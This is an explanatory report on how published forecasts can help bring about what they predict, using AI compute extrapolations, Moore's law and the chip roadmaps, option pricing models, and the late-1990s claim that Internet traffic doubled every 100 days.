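# How forecasts of AI computing power help raise the money that makes them come true

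## How a forecast can help bring about what it predicts

Compute is the computing power that AI developers use to train and run their models. People measure it in arithmetic operations, in chips, or in the watts of electricity that the chips draw. Since about 2018, researchers, company founders and investors have published charts and stories predicting that AI compute will grow exponentially for years. Others have acted on them by investing in AI companies, ordering chips, planning power stations and arguing for new policy. Some of what they built is the compute that the charts had projected. How much the forecasts helped cause this growth is therefore a serious question, as it would not be for a forecast of an eclipse.

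Most of these forecasts are compute extrapolations, which extend the past growth of AI compute into the future, often as a basis for predicting what AI will be able to do. If the compute behind the largest AI models grows fourfold a year, it will grow 256-fold in four years (4 × 4 × 4 × 4). Forecasters often give such figures in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and 256 is about 2.4 of them (10 to the power 2.4 is roughly 250). Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a chart whose vertical axis rises by factors of ten, which makes the trend easy to extend without explaining who will pay for the additional compute.

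Extra compute seems worth having because of a scaling law, a measured pattern in which a model's prediction error falls predictably as compute, data and model size rise. For a language model, the error reflects how badly it guesses the next piece of a text. Researchers usually fit a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the error that can still be removed. These gains are regular but expensive. With an exponent of 0.05, chosen for illustration, ten times the compute cuts the removable error by about 11 percent, and 256 times the compute cuts it by about 24 percent.

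A scaling law predicts about how far the error will fall if somebody spends a given amount. To predict whether anybody will spend that amount, a forecaster has to anticipate the behavior of people who may be reading the forecast. It helps to distinguish input forecasts, which predict what people will spend or build, from output forecasts, which predict what AI systems will be able to do or earn.

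### From money to revenue and back

Accounts of compute growth rely on a chain of causes: money buys chips and power, which provide compute; compute improves AI capability; capability brings in revenue; and revenue, or the hope of it, attracts more money. A published forecast can directly affect only some of these links.

| Link | What carries it | Can a forecast influence it directly? |
|---|---|---|
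| Money to chips and power | Orders, factories, construction, grid connections | Yes. Suppliers and utilities add capacity according to what they expect to sell |
| Chips and power to compute | Engineering | No |
| Compute to capability | Training methods, data, the regularities behind scaling laws | No |
| Capability to revenue | Customers' decisions to buy | Somewhat. A firm may sign up early because it expects better models soon |
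| Revenue, or the hope of it, to money | Decisions of investors, lenders and boards | Yes, and here most of all |

The last row matters most because of timing. A data center takes years to plan, build and fill, so whoever pays for it has to decide long before the revenue arrives. They have to rely on forecasts, where investors in a slower business could use sales figures. Belief affects the middle rows indirectly, because an investor's confidence can make a chip faster or a model more accurate only by attracting people and money.

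The chain could also break at those middle links. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that more compute in initial training was still improving models, though a growing share of the gains came from techniques applied afterwards. It described the hundreds of billions of dollars that developers had announced for data centers as a bet that computing power would remain important. It also said that progress through 2030 could plausibly slow for lack of data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically. A forecast of inputs such as computing power can come true in any of these cases, at least for a while.

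### Merton's bank

A prediction that causes itself to come true is usually called a self-fulfilling prophecy, a name that comes from the American sociologist Merton (1948). *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* illustrates the idea with a parable about the Last National Bank, a sound institution in 1932. One Wednesday a rumor spreads that the bank is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms others, and by the end of Thursday the bank really is insolvent. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so its soundness had always depended on most people believing in it. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

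Under Merton's strict definition, a self-fulfilling prophecy is "in the beginning, a false definition of the situation", and it prompts behavior that makes the false idea come true. Merton called the result a reign of error, because the prophet can point to the ruined bank as proof of having been right. In a footnote, Merton also named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behavior in a way that makes the prophecy fail. It is now usually called a self-defeating forecast.

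Compute forecasts fit the strict definition badly because it requires the prediction to be false at first. The rumor about Millingville's bank was false when it started, since the bank was solvent on the Wednesday morning. A forecast that a country will have 10 gigawatts of data centers in three years is not false in that way, because the outcome depends on decisions that nobody has made yet. This report uses a wider definition, which counts a forecast as self-fulfilling whenever publishing it makes the predicted outcome more likely, so even a well-founded forecast can qualify. The drawback is that one can no longer identify a self-fulfilling forecast by finding an initial error, and has to ask what would have happened without the forecast.

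Merton's essay suggests a way to test whether a belief produced the fact that seems to confirm it, which is to see whether the fact persists once the belief is gone. The essay is mainly about racial prejudice, and one of its examples is a white trade unionist who wanted to keep Black workers out of the union because he believed they were strikebreakers. Exclusion from the unions shut Black workers out of most other jobs and left many with little choice but to take work behind a picket line, which gave the unionist evidence for his belief. Merton observed that Black strikebreakers had almost disappeared from industries whose unions had admitted Black workers. The test is hard to run for AI computing power because there is only one AI industry, and it developed alongside the forecasts, so there is no industry without them to compare it with.

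### When a public forecast can still be right

If people react to forecasts, an honest forecaster may seem bound to be wrong. The economist Oskar Morgenstern reached roughly that conclusion in a 1928 thesis, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025). *Reflexive Prediction* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1965) describes the worry as an infinite regress: the forecaster publishes a figure corrected for the public's reaction, the public reacts to the corrected figure and makes it wrong too, and so on.

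In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a published forecast can be correct even if people react to it, and Herbert Simon showed the same for the special case of election polls. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) summarizes the argument. If P is the published forecast and p is the outcome, then p = R(P), where R stands for everybody's reaction to the forecast. The forecast is correct if it equals a value P\* for which R(P\*) = P\*. Such a value exists as long as R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, and the quantities stay within bounds.

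For a single quantity, a graph shows why at least one forecast must be correct if the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast changes. If a country could build anything from 0 to 20 gigawatts, we can plot the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis, then draw the diagonal where the two are equal. At a forecast of 0, the curve is on or above the diagonal because the outcome can't be less than 0. At a forecast of 20, it is on or below the diagonal because the outcome can't be more than 20. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct. The proof for many quantities at once uses the same idea but needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, from topology.

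For example, in a hypothetical election, a candidate would get 55 percent of the vote if nobody published a poll. Each point above 50 in a published poll makes some supporters complacent and lowers the candidate's share by a quarter of a point. A pollster who publishes 55 will look careless when the candidate gets 53.75, but one who publishes 54 will be right, because complacency will lower the result by one point to 54.

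If this pollster knows R, they can publish the correct figure of 54 the first time, without working towards it through a series of failed polls. The philosopher Roger Buck had read the theorem as requiring such a series, and Grunberg and Modigliani replied that this was a mistake. But as Palacio-Vera points out, the forecaster must know the whole system, including how far people will believe the forecast, and each degree of belief has its own correct figure, so a correct forecast can exist without anyone being able to find it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that under uncertainty a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

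### The loop in one equation

The simplest reaction is a straight line:

outcome = a + b × forecast

Here a is the amount people would build regardless of any forecast, and b is the feedback strength, or how much the outcome changes when the published forecast changes by one unit. As an invented example, suppose a is 6 gigawatts of data centers, and each additional gigawatt in a widely read forecast leads companies to build another 0.4. The self-consistent forecast, the one that proves correct after everyone has reacted to it, must equal 6 plus 0.4 times itself. It is therefore a / (1 − b) = 6 / 0.6 = 10 gigawatts.

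If an enthusiast forecasts 12 gigawatts, companies build 6 + 4.8 = 10.8, and the forecast is 1.2 gigawatts too high. If nobody had listened, companies would have built 6, and the forecast would have been 6 too high. The forecast's influence on companies removed four-fifths of the error, and the enthusiast's understanding of the industry played no part. In general, the error equals (1 − b) times the distance between the published forecast and the self-consistent one, so the closer b is to 1, the less a fulfilled forecast proves about the forecaster's judgment.

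The value of b determines the kind of loop. If b is zero, there is no loop, and the forecast has no more effect on the outcome than an astronomer's prediction has on a comet.

Between 0 and 1 the forecast is partly self-fulfilling. An exaggerated figure gets more built than would otherwise go up, though less than it promised. If someone publishes 6, sees 8.4 built, publishes 8.4 for the next round, sees 9.36, and carries on like this, the figures settle toward 10. (This assumes that a and b hold still from one round to the next, which over several years of an investment boom they would not.)

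When b is below 0, the forecast is self-defeating, as in the invented election, where b was −0.25. The same could happen with compute if a forecast of enormous electricity demand frightened towns into refusing permits, since a higher forecast would then mean fewer data centers. With a = 14 and b = −0.4, the self-consistent forecast is again 10, but publishing a forecast of 12 now leads to an outcome of 9.2.

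When b is above 1, the outcome changes by more than the forecast does. Suppose b is 1.2 and a is −2, where the negative a means only that nothing gets built unless the forecast passes a certain minimum. A forecast of 10 still comes out exactly right, but a forecast of 11 yields 11.2 and a forecast of 9 yields 8.8. If each result becomes the next forecast, the gap from 10 widens every time. Ten is therefore a tipping point, with a boom above it and a collapse below it. Merton's depositors were on the collapse side of a similar tipping point. If a is positive, there is no tipping point, and every forecast turns out too low until money, chips or power run short and the straight line is no longer a fair description.

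The equation is hard to apply to a real case because the forecast and the outcome alone don't determine a and b. A forecast of 12 followed by an outcome of 10.8 fits a = 6 and b = 0.4. It also fits a = 10.8 and b = 0, in which case the forecast had no effect, and a = 1.2 and b = 0.8, in which case the forecast accounted for nearly all of the outcome.

### The statistical version

Machine learning researchers have found the same loop where companies use models to make decisions about the people whose behavior the models predict. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that estimates a loan applicant's risk of default. If the estimate is high, the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome being predicted. A model is performatively stable if it is the best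 available model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on that data would not change it.

One of their examples is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The stable forecast is μ / (1 − ε), where μ is the bias that would exist anyway and ε is the strength of the feedback. This is the same formula as a / (1 − b). The forecast with the smallest average squared error is μ / (1 − 2ε), which is more extreme when ε is positive. If μ = 0.24 and ε = 0.2, then when the coin leans toward heads, the stable forecast is an 80 percent chance of heads, and heads comes up 80 percent of the time. If a forecaster announces 90 percent instead, heads comes up 82 percent of the time. The 90 percent forecast is wrong about the odds but has a lower squared error, 0.154 against 0.16, because it makes the coin more predictable, so scoring forecasters on accuracy can reward exaggeration.

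Perdomo's later solo paper returns to the question raised in 1954 and supplies what the existence proofs lacked, an algorithm for finding forecasts that agree with outcomes on average. It works even when the reaction to the forecasts is unknown and full of jumps, provided that the outcomes stay within bounds. The algorithm draws forecasts partly at random and learns from many cases. Its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases, so it is more useful to a bank with thousands of borrowers than to someone forecasting the world's AI compute for 2030, who has only one case.

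Perdomo also argues that matching outcomes is not enough to make a forecast good, because a forecast can match them perfectly and explain none of their variation. If a bank's chance of failing always equals the chance newspapers report, a report of 50 percent is perfectly calibrated but about as uninformative as a forecast can be. A report of zero would be just as well calibrated and would leave no uncertainty, because the bank would be certain to survive.

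### Models that made markets, and unmade them

Most of this is theory, but the best-studied real case concerns options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell something, such as shares, at a set price up to a given date. Around 1970 the economists Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton (the sociologist's son) worked out a model of what an option should cost, on assumptions that included trading without fees. The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in April 1973. According to MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity*, a trader named Mathew Gladstein, who had arranged to receive the model's prices, found that market prices were 30 to 40 percent higher and called Scholes to complain that the model was a joke. Scholes and Merton checked the model and stood by it. Gladstein then asked his firm for more money to sell the options that were overpriced according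 to the model.

Selling of that kind pushes prices toward the model. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, concluded that option theory succeeded because traders used it and markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate, not because it had discovered existing price patterns. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie has made stronger and weaker versions of this claim. In *An Equation and its Worlds*, MacKenzie (2003) argues that the theory changed the world in a way that generally made the theory more true, though never completely or permanently. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* applies this idea to the chip industry, where Moore's law has served as a shared target.

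Besides affecting prices, the Black-Scholes model made the options exchange more respectable. Regulators had long suspected that options were a form of gambling, and MacKenzie and Bamford cite the exchange's own lawyer, who believed that Black and Scholes's work ended that suspicion. This is perhaps the closest parallel to an investor looking at a compute chart, since in both cases a calculation makes a large bet look prudent.

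Using the same model could also create conditions at odds with it, which MacKenzie and Bamford call counterperformativity. Black, Scholes and Merton assumed that each price change is independent of the one before and that extreme movements are very rare. Traders who use the model to hedge against losses sell shares as the price falls, and when enough of them sell together, they deepen the fall. MacKenzie and Bamford's main example is the crash of 19 October 1987. A second route to counterperformativity is gaming, where financiers learn what a regulator's model measures and arrange their affairs around it, as happened before the banking crisis of 2007–08. A third is deliberate, as when people adopted Benoit Mandelbrot's models of violently unstable markets to make such markets less likely. In the equation above, b can change sign, so a forecast that speeds up building in one year may slow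 it in a later one by driving up the price of chips and electricity.

Ortmann (2026), in *But what is ‘Performativity of Science’?*, complains that scholars have used "performativity" for almost any effect of science on the world, and separates out the effects that change the thing a claim is about and so change how true the claim is. By this distinction, a compute forecast that makes its author famous or lifts a share price, but adds no computing capacity, has had an effect without helping to fulfil itself.

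Even in Chicago, where there are decades of trading records and participants willing to talk, MacKenzie and Bamford judge it difficult or impossible to determine exactly what the model caused. For example, trading costs have fallen far since 1973, which brought the market closer to the model's assumption of no costs, but they consider the model at most one factor in that fall.

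## Moore's law as a schedule for the chip industry

In 1965 *Electronics* magazine asked Gordon Moore, head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, what would happen to electronic components over the next ten years. Fairchild made integrated circuits, or chips, which combine transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. Moore plotted five points, starting with the company's first flat transistor in 1959, and found that the number of components per chip had roughly doubled every year. The newest chip had about 64. Ten more doublings would multiply that by 1,024, so Moore predicted 65,000 by 1975.

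Moore's forecast was about the number of components per chip at which each component costs least. Adding components makes each one cheaper until defects ruin too many chips, as the lithography specialist Chris Mack explains in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. Moore put the lowest-cost number at about 10 in 1962 and 50 in 1965, according to Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002).

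The article also had a commercial purpose. According to *Moore's Law@50* (Laws, 2015), it began as an internal document meant to encourage Fairchild's customers to design computers around the company's most advanced chips. Chips then cost more than hand-wired circuits, and the only real buyers were NASA and the US military. The forecast was therefore first meant for people whose orders could help it come true.

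Moore revisited his forecast in 1975, when he was at Intel, which he had co-founded. The company was preparing a memory chip with about 32,000 components, half the number he had predicted. Flamm (2004), in *Moore’s Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, describes how Moore explained the growth since 1959. Chips had become 20 times larger and components 32 times denser, which left a factor of about 100 for what Moore called cleverness in design (20 × 32 × 100 = 64,000). Moore thought there was little left to gain from cleverness, and predicted that by the end of the decade the number of components per chip would double about every two years. Carver Mead, an engineer at Caltech, coined the name "Moore's law". Moore never gave the popular figure of 18 months, which he attributed to an Intel colleague who had combined the two-year doubling with rising processor speeds.

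### How a curve sets dates

A chipmaker that wants to sell a new generation of memory chips in three years needs a machine that prints finer lines on silicon, along with new chemicals, etching equipment and testing equipment. It buys most of these from other companies, and if one is late, it can't use the rest.

The company that builds the printing machine has to start work years before anyone orders it. If it finishes too early, its customers will still be waiting for other equipment and won't buy. If it finishes too late, they will have bought from a competitor. So the supplier and the chipmakers each need to know when the other will be ready. They can read the same date off a curve they already know, and so can all the other suppliers. The historian Cyrus Mody, writing in IEEE Spectrum, notes that this shared schedule mattered more as chipmakers moved long-range research out to equipment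 vendors, universities and consortia, which could not see everything the others were doing.

Chip buyers also came to rely on Moore's law. *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"* (Schaller, 1996) cites Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft, who found that the company's word processor had grown from 27,000 lines of code in 1982 to about 2 million. Programmers wrote for the faster processors and larger memories they expected, and their programs then gave people a reason to buy that hardware.

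Competition kept firms to the schedule. Flamm calls Moore's law through the 1980s a "self-reinforcing expectations mechanism", in which companies planned around the schedule because they believed their competitors would, and probably not because it was the most profitable pace in itself. If everyone had expected new generations every four years instead of every three, that pace might have sustained itself too. In the feedback model, more than one forecast could have been self-consistent.

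Chipmakers that fell behind schedule could lose sales to faster rivals, as American memory manufacturers did in the early 1980s. Around 1980 most of them tried to build the 64-kilobit generation with techniques meant for the next one, and ran into delays. Japanese firms improved their existing designs instead and reached the market almost two years earlier. The cost of each chip fell quickly as production grew, so by the time the American firms caught up, their Japanese rivals could already charge less. By 1983 Japanese companies held about three-quarters of the world market for this type of memory.

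### Writing the schedule down

In 1987 American chipmakers, alarmed by this competition, formed a research consortium called SEMATECH, and the US Defense Department paid half of its $200 million annual budget. In 1992 the US industry published its first national technology roadmap. Chipmakers and suppliers had worked out together which technologies the next generations of chips would need, when each had to be ready, and which unsolved problems could hold up the rest. The 1994 edition stated as its central assumption that Moore's law would continue, so it set targets for firms by extrapolating from their past progress.

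Firms twice moved faster than the published schedule. The 1994 roadmap had a new generation of manufacturing technology arriving every three years, but the next one came a year early. In 1997 the planners shortened the following interval to two years. Their 1999 edition returned to a longer cycle, but the industry still introduced another generation after only two years, in 2001. The roadmaps were better at speeding the industry up than at slowing it down, perhaps because a firm that expects its competitors to meet a deadline has a reason to beat it.

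Flamm doubts that anyone can separate the possible causes of this acceleration. Firms may have moved faster because the roadmap helped them coordinate their research, or because announcing ambitious dates convinced suppliers that the pace was about to change. American manufacturers also faced competition from Korean and Taiwanese ones at the time, which might have forced a faster cycle even without a roadmap.

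From 1998 the roadmap was international, with industry associations in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan taking part. By 2003 its working groups had 936 affiliated companies.

### Did the forecast drive the industry?

Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Moore designed the law as a tool for driving innovation inside Fairchild and Intel, selling their chips and beating competitors. Intel could keep pace with the law only if other companies developed the necessary materials and machines, so Moore and his closest associates promoted it throughout the industry and then set up the roadmaps. In Lécuyer's view, this helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

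The origin of the 1965 article supports this reading. So does a 2002 remark by Craig Barrett, then Intel's chief executive, that keeping to Moore's law was a "fundamental expectation" that everyone at the company accepted. But Moore later said he doubted that anybody had planned a business around his 1975 forecast. Intel also could not always afford the schedule it promoted. In the mid-1980s it had a leading design for the next generation of memory chips, but it left that market because the factories would have cost about $400 million, with no obvious prospect of profit. Other memory makers carried on with new generations after Intel left, which is hard to explain if the schedule depended mainly on Intel.

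The industry's success in keeping to Moore's schedule is easier to explain if the schedule had become a shared expectation. In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) argues that promises about technology turn into requirements, and the history of memory chips fits that description well. Moore had presented the schedule as a likely outcome, but it became something a company had to achieve to stay in business. In 1996, Moore said the law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" and pointed to the industry's roadmap as one of the reasons. Mead, who had done early calculations of how small transistors could get, said Moore's observation gave engineers "permission to believe that it would keep going".

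This explanation fits the first decade poorly. Between 1965 and 1975 the law had no name, no roadmap and little influence on anyone's plans, yet the number of components per chip grew roughly as Moore had predicted. Moore's inside knowledge probably helped his forecast, since the last of his five data points was a chip that Fairchild had not yet released.

Tuomi denies that Moore's law drove the industry or was ever accurate. Tuomi found that the number of transistors in Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 processor of the mid-1980s, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. Moore's own evidence was selective. His charts had a gap between 1965 and 1968, when the industry could not produce chips as complex as the curve allowed. Most of the Intel chips in his 1979 paper fell between ten and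 a thousand times below the curve, but by then he was describing it as a limit, which made it hard to prove wrong.

Tuomi's figures rule out the 18-month version, which would have put more than a billion transistors on a processor by 2000, when the Pentium 4 had 42 million. They fit the 1975 forecast of a doubling every two years much better. Intel's first processor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and growth from there to 42 million averages one doubling every 24.5 months, though the pace varied widely. The Pentium 4 caught up partly because most of its transistors were memory, which designers had moved onto the processor chip. An inaccurate schedule can still influence firms, because they can organize their work around it even if they don't meet it.

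The more serious part of Tuomi's argument is that a shared belief could get a factory built on time but could not create demand for its chips. Tuomi describes how new products from outside the industry repeatedly rescued it: calculators, then larger computers, then the IBM personal computer in the 1980s and the Internet in the 1990s. Nobody who followed the curve in 1975 had arranged for any of these. But in one of Tuomi's own examples, expecting lower costs helped to bring them about. In the early 1960s Moore's colleague Robert Noyce promised to sell chips for much less than they cost to make, because he thought costs would fall. Low prices bring in more orders, and larger production runs reduce costs.

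Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes a rival explanation from the engineer Wally Rhines, who argues that Moore's law is one instance of a general learning curve, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage as people gain experience of making something. Rhines traces this pattern back through single transistors to vacuum tubes, before Moore's law could have influenced the industry. But a learning curve relates cost to the amount produced, and does not determine how much will be produced by a given year. That amount depends on investment, and investors in chip factories had to rely on expectations.

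Shared belief in Moore's law probably had a large effect on when new generations of chips arrived from about 1980 onward, and Intel's promotion of the law helped spread that belief. There is much less reason to think the belief made it possible to keep shrinking transistors, or created most of the demand for them.

### The effort behind a smooth line

A chart of Moore's law shows the number of transistors on a chip but not what it took to put them there. In his 1979 paper, Moore drew another exponential curve, for the hours of labor spent designing chips. He calculated that, with wages and support costs rising by 10 percent a year, design costs were doubling every two years. Design costs had once been small compared with manufacturing costs, but they were becoming the larger of the two.

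Research effort rose steeply too. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that the doubling now required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. At a constant rate of doubling, that means each researcher contributes about one-eighteenth as much to it as before, a decline that transistor counts alone don't show.

Factories also became more expensive. Rock's law, named after the venture capitalist Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Schaller puts the cost, in 1995 dollars, at $14 million in 1966 and $1.5 billion in 1995, a doubling every 4.3 years. Rock's law has been less accurate since then. It would have put the cost of a new factory at about $48 billion by 2015, when Samsung was planning one for about $14 billion.

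Chipmakers could bear these costs for decades because their machines got faster and their sales grew. Mack points out that by 2015 lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, cost 100 times as much as they had 35 years earlier, but also worked 100 times as fast. According to Flamm's figures, chip manufacturing rose from 0.09 percent of the US economy in 1965 to 0.77 percent in 1997. That growth helped pay for research and factories, but no industry can keep multiplying its share of the economy eightfold every three decades.

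When a forecast extends a straight line on a logarithmic chart, the line may be straight because progress is easy or because people are spending more and more to keep it straight. The chart looks the same in both cases until the money runs short. To tell them apart, a forecaster also needs to chart the effort behind the trend and estimate how long that effort can keep growing.

### What belief could not change

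For about three decades, making a transistor smaller also made it faster and reduced the power it needed. This pattern is called Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. In the early 2000s, as transistors shrank below 100 nanometers (billionths of a meter), current began to leak through them even when they were switched off, so engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. Smaller transistors were no longer automatically faster and more efficient, but the industry was still planning around Moore's law.

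Smaller transistors were still cheaper, but that advantage was shrinking too. Chipmakers had expected to move to a new kind of lithography, using extreme ultraviolet light, as early as 2004. It was still not ready in 2015, so they printed the finest patterns in two passes, which took twice as long. Mack estimated that over the previous decade the cost of a square centimeter of finished silicon had risen by about 10 percent a year, while the area of a transistor had shrunk by about 25 percent a year. The cost per transistor was still falling by about 17 percent a year (1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825), but Mack thought rising lithography costs might soon end that decline.

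Fewer companies could afford to continue. In a statement published in eeNews Europe's *Intel on Moore’s Law setting the record straight*, Intel said that equipping an existing factory building cost up to $7 billion and that it expected more manufacturers to drop out or merge. Having fewer companies also weakened the case for a common timetable, which is most useful when many firms need to agree on a date.

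The number of transistors per chip kept growing on schedule for longer than the benefits did. The Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor* notes that in 2017, chips with 30 billion transistors still fitted the 1975 forecast. Merritt's *Chip Heads Gauge Silicon Roadmap* (2018) reports that a year later, engineers from AMD, ARM and Intel disagreed in public about whether transistor counts were still doubling every two years. ARM's Rob Aitken pointed out that the step from 16-nanometer to 10-nanometer production had taken three years.

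By then the international roadmap had ended. Its organizers published the last edition in 2016 and replaced it with a broader roadmap covering whole devices and systems. The new roadmap was still appearing in 2023, when its chairman, Paolo Gargini, wrote an editorial called *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues*.

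## The claim that Internet traffic doubled every 100 days

Chipmakers that kept to Moore's schedule could usually sell what they made. The companies that laid optical fiber in the late 1990s also had a forecast, which was that Internet traffic would keep doubling every 100 days. They raised the money and built the networks, but the traffic came years too late for most of them.

The claim came from UUNET, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom. UUNET was one of the largest operators of Internet backbones, the high-capacity lines that carry traffic between cities. *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, Dreazen's 2002 investigation for the Wall Street Journal, traced the claim's first formal appearance to a 1997 white paper from Inktomi, whose software helped networks cope with heavy traffic. The white paper quoted UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell, who estimated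 that traffic was doubling every 100 days and predicted a long shortage of capacity.

In April 1998 the claim appeared in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy*. One chapter attributed the estimate to UUNET and cited Inktomi's paper in an endnote. The introduction stated it as fact, just after a warning that reliable economy-wide statistics were hard to find. The Associated Press then reported that, according to the government, traffic was doubling every 100 days. *Growth in the "New Economy"* (Galbi, 2000) observed that such claims had become more general and more authoritative the further they got from their source. Galbi was an economist at the Federal Communications Commission, whose former chairman, Reed Hundt, had just published a book that gave the doubling time as 90 days without citing a source.

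Executives used the claim to argue for building more fiber networks. James Crowe, the head of the fiber company Level 3, told financial analysts when presenting its third-quarter 2000 results that traffic was doubling every three or four months. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, did more than anyone to check the claim. According to his paper *Internet growth*, Crowe offered the doubling rate as proof that the US supply of fiber could not meet demand over the next few years.

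### Capacity or traffic

In a talk at Stanford in May 2000, *Racing with an exponential*, O'Dell explained how UUNET measured its growth. The company multiplied the speed of each line by its length and added up the results. This total was doubling about every four months. Galbi noted that a company that extended its network from 100 miles to 1,000 at the same speed would count that as tenfold growth, even if its customers sent no more data.

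In an email that November, O'Dell wrote that traffic entering UUNET's network was doubling every year, but that capacity had to double about every four months to carry it, because any computer might send data to any other and the flows shifted without warning. A network does need spare capacity to handle such shifts, but capacity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. If traffic only doubles each year, each unit of traffic needs four times as much capacity after one year and 64 times as much after three.

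Odlyzko doubted that even UUNET's capacity had grown so fast. *Internet growth myths* starts from the company's boast that it had enough 622-megabit lines to circle the earth ten times, or about 250,000 miles of them, and works backwards. If capacity had grown eightfold a year for six years, it would have multiplied by about 262,000, so UUNET would have had roughly one mile of such line at the end of 1994. (Odlyzko got an eighth of a mile, by counting one year too many.) Either figure is far too small for a national network.

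Still, the claim seems to have begun partly as a description of how fast one company was expanding its network. Odlyzko (2010) concluded that O'Dell and John Sidgmore, UUNET's chief executive, were mostly talking about UUNET's own capacity between 1997 and 2001. At a conference in 1998, the engineer Bob Lucky asked Sidgmore about traffic and Sidgmore answered about capacity, apparently without either of them noticing. In a keynote reported in InternetNews' *Networld + Interop*, Sidgmore said that "bandwidth requirements" were doubling every three and a half months, which could mean traffic or capacity. Chan later wrote in *Uunet's John Sidgmore preaches his technological gospel to Yvonne Chan*, based on an interview with him, that the whole Internet was doubling in size at that rate.

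Some of UUNET's statements were ambiguous, but in September 2000 its chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, plainly told the Washington Post that Internet usage had doubled every three months for five years. WorldCom officials later conceded to Dreazen that traffic had rarely, if ever, doubled every 100 days, but denied that the company had meant to mislead anyone.

### How far off it was

Doubling every 100 days means 3.65 doublings a year, which multiplies traffic by about 12.6. After three years, traffic would be about 2,000 times its starting level, compared with 8 times if it doubled once a year.

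Traffic did grow at roughly the faster rate in 1995 and 1996, rising about a hundredfold when web browsers and flat-rate pricing brought the general public online. Growth then slowed, and traffic roughly doubled each year, as Odlyzko and an AT&T colleague, Kerry Coffman, reported in October 1998 in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*. The table compares Odlyzko's later estimates of traffic on US backbones with the traffic each growth rate would have produced from the end of 1996.

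| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | If doubling every year | If doubling every 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 3,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 6,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 12,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 24,000 | 37 million |

Odlyzko extrapolated these estimates from limited evidence because good public measurements stopped in 1994. But doubling every 100 days would have made traffic in 2000 a thousand times the top of his range, and no plausible measurement error is that large.

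Anyone could have rejected the claim without current traffic data. Odlyzko took the 15 terabytes a month that the US backbone carried at the end of 1994 and doubled it every three months for six years. Divided among a generous estimate of 500 million users worldwide, that traffic would have averaged about 1.5 million bits per second per user, day and night. Most people had modems that carried at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

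### Why people went on believing it

Until the end of 1994, the National Science Foundation paid for the US Internet backbone, and traffic on it was well measured. The private carriers that took over often treated traffic figures as trade secrets. According to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*, the industry came to rely on market analysts, who had to estimate national traffic from incomplete and sometimes inaccurate data.

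In 2010 Odlyzko asked network engineers what they had thought of the claim at the time, and posted a summary of their replies. Newcomers at small companies had tended to take it seriously, and one remembered traffic growing a thousandfold in two years. Veterans at large networks had been sure by the late 1990s that it was false, because they could see how much data UUNET exchanged with their own networks and suppliers told them about deliveries of equipment. But they kept quiet in public, some of them out of loyalty to a small profession. At Genuity, another backbone operator, senior managers worried that if they reported slower growth, people would suspect the company of losing market share.

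The claim also helped managers at AT&T's Internet unit get money from the rest of the corporation, because it made AT&T seem to be falling behind. The managers had been telling customers that Internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. When Odlyzko persuaded them at the end of 2000 that it was only doubling each year, many seemed disappointed, even though AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold and the company was therefore gaining ground.

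The surge in traffic in 1995–96 ran into shortages of equipment and local lines. Carriers caught up with a burst of building in 1997 and 1998, just after traffic growth had slowed. Odlyzko thinks this burst made the claim more credible. A company couldn't see its rivals' traffic records, but it could see them digging up the streets and easily assume they had customers waiting.

Most of the people repeating the claim had something to sell. UUNET sold backbone capacity, Level 3 sold space on its fiber, and investment banks earned fees by raising money for new networks. In April 1998 Jack Grubman, an analyst at Salomon Smith Barney, recommended Level 3, arguing that bandwidth, like an attic, always fills up. O'Dell told the Stanford audience, which included equipment makers, that UUNET's next upgrade would need four times the world's annual output of one type of laser. Asked whether anyone would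 use the new network, he said "it's the job of the sales people to make sure we need it". Even in 2002, manufacturers and their trade association were predicting a fiber shortage (Hardy, 2002, *Is too much fiber not enough?*).

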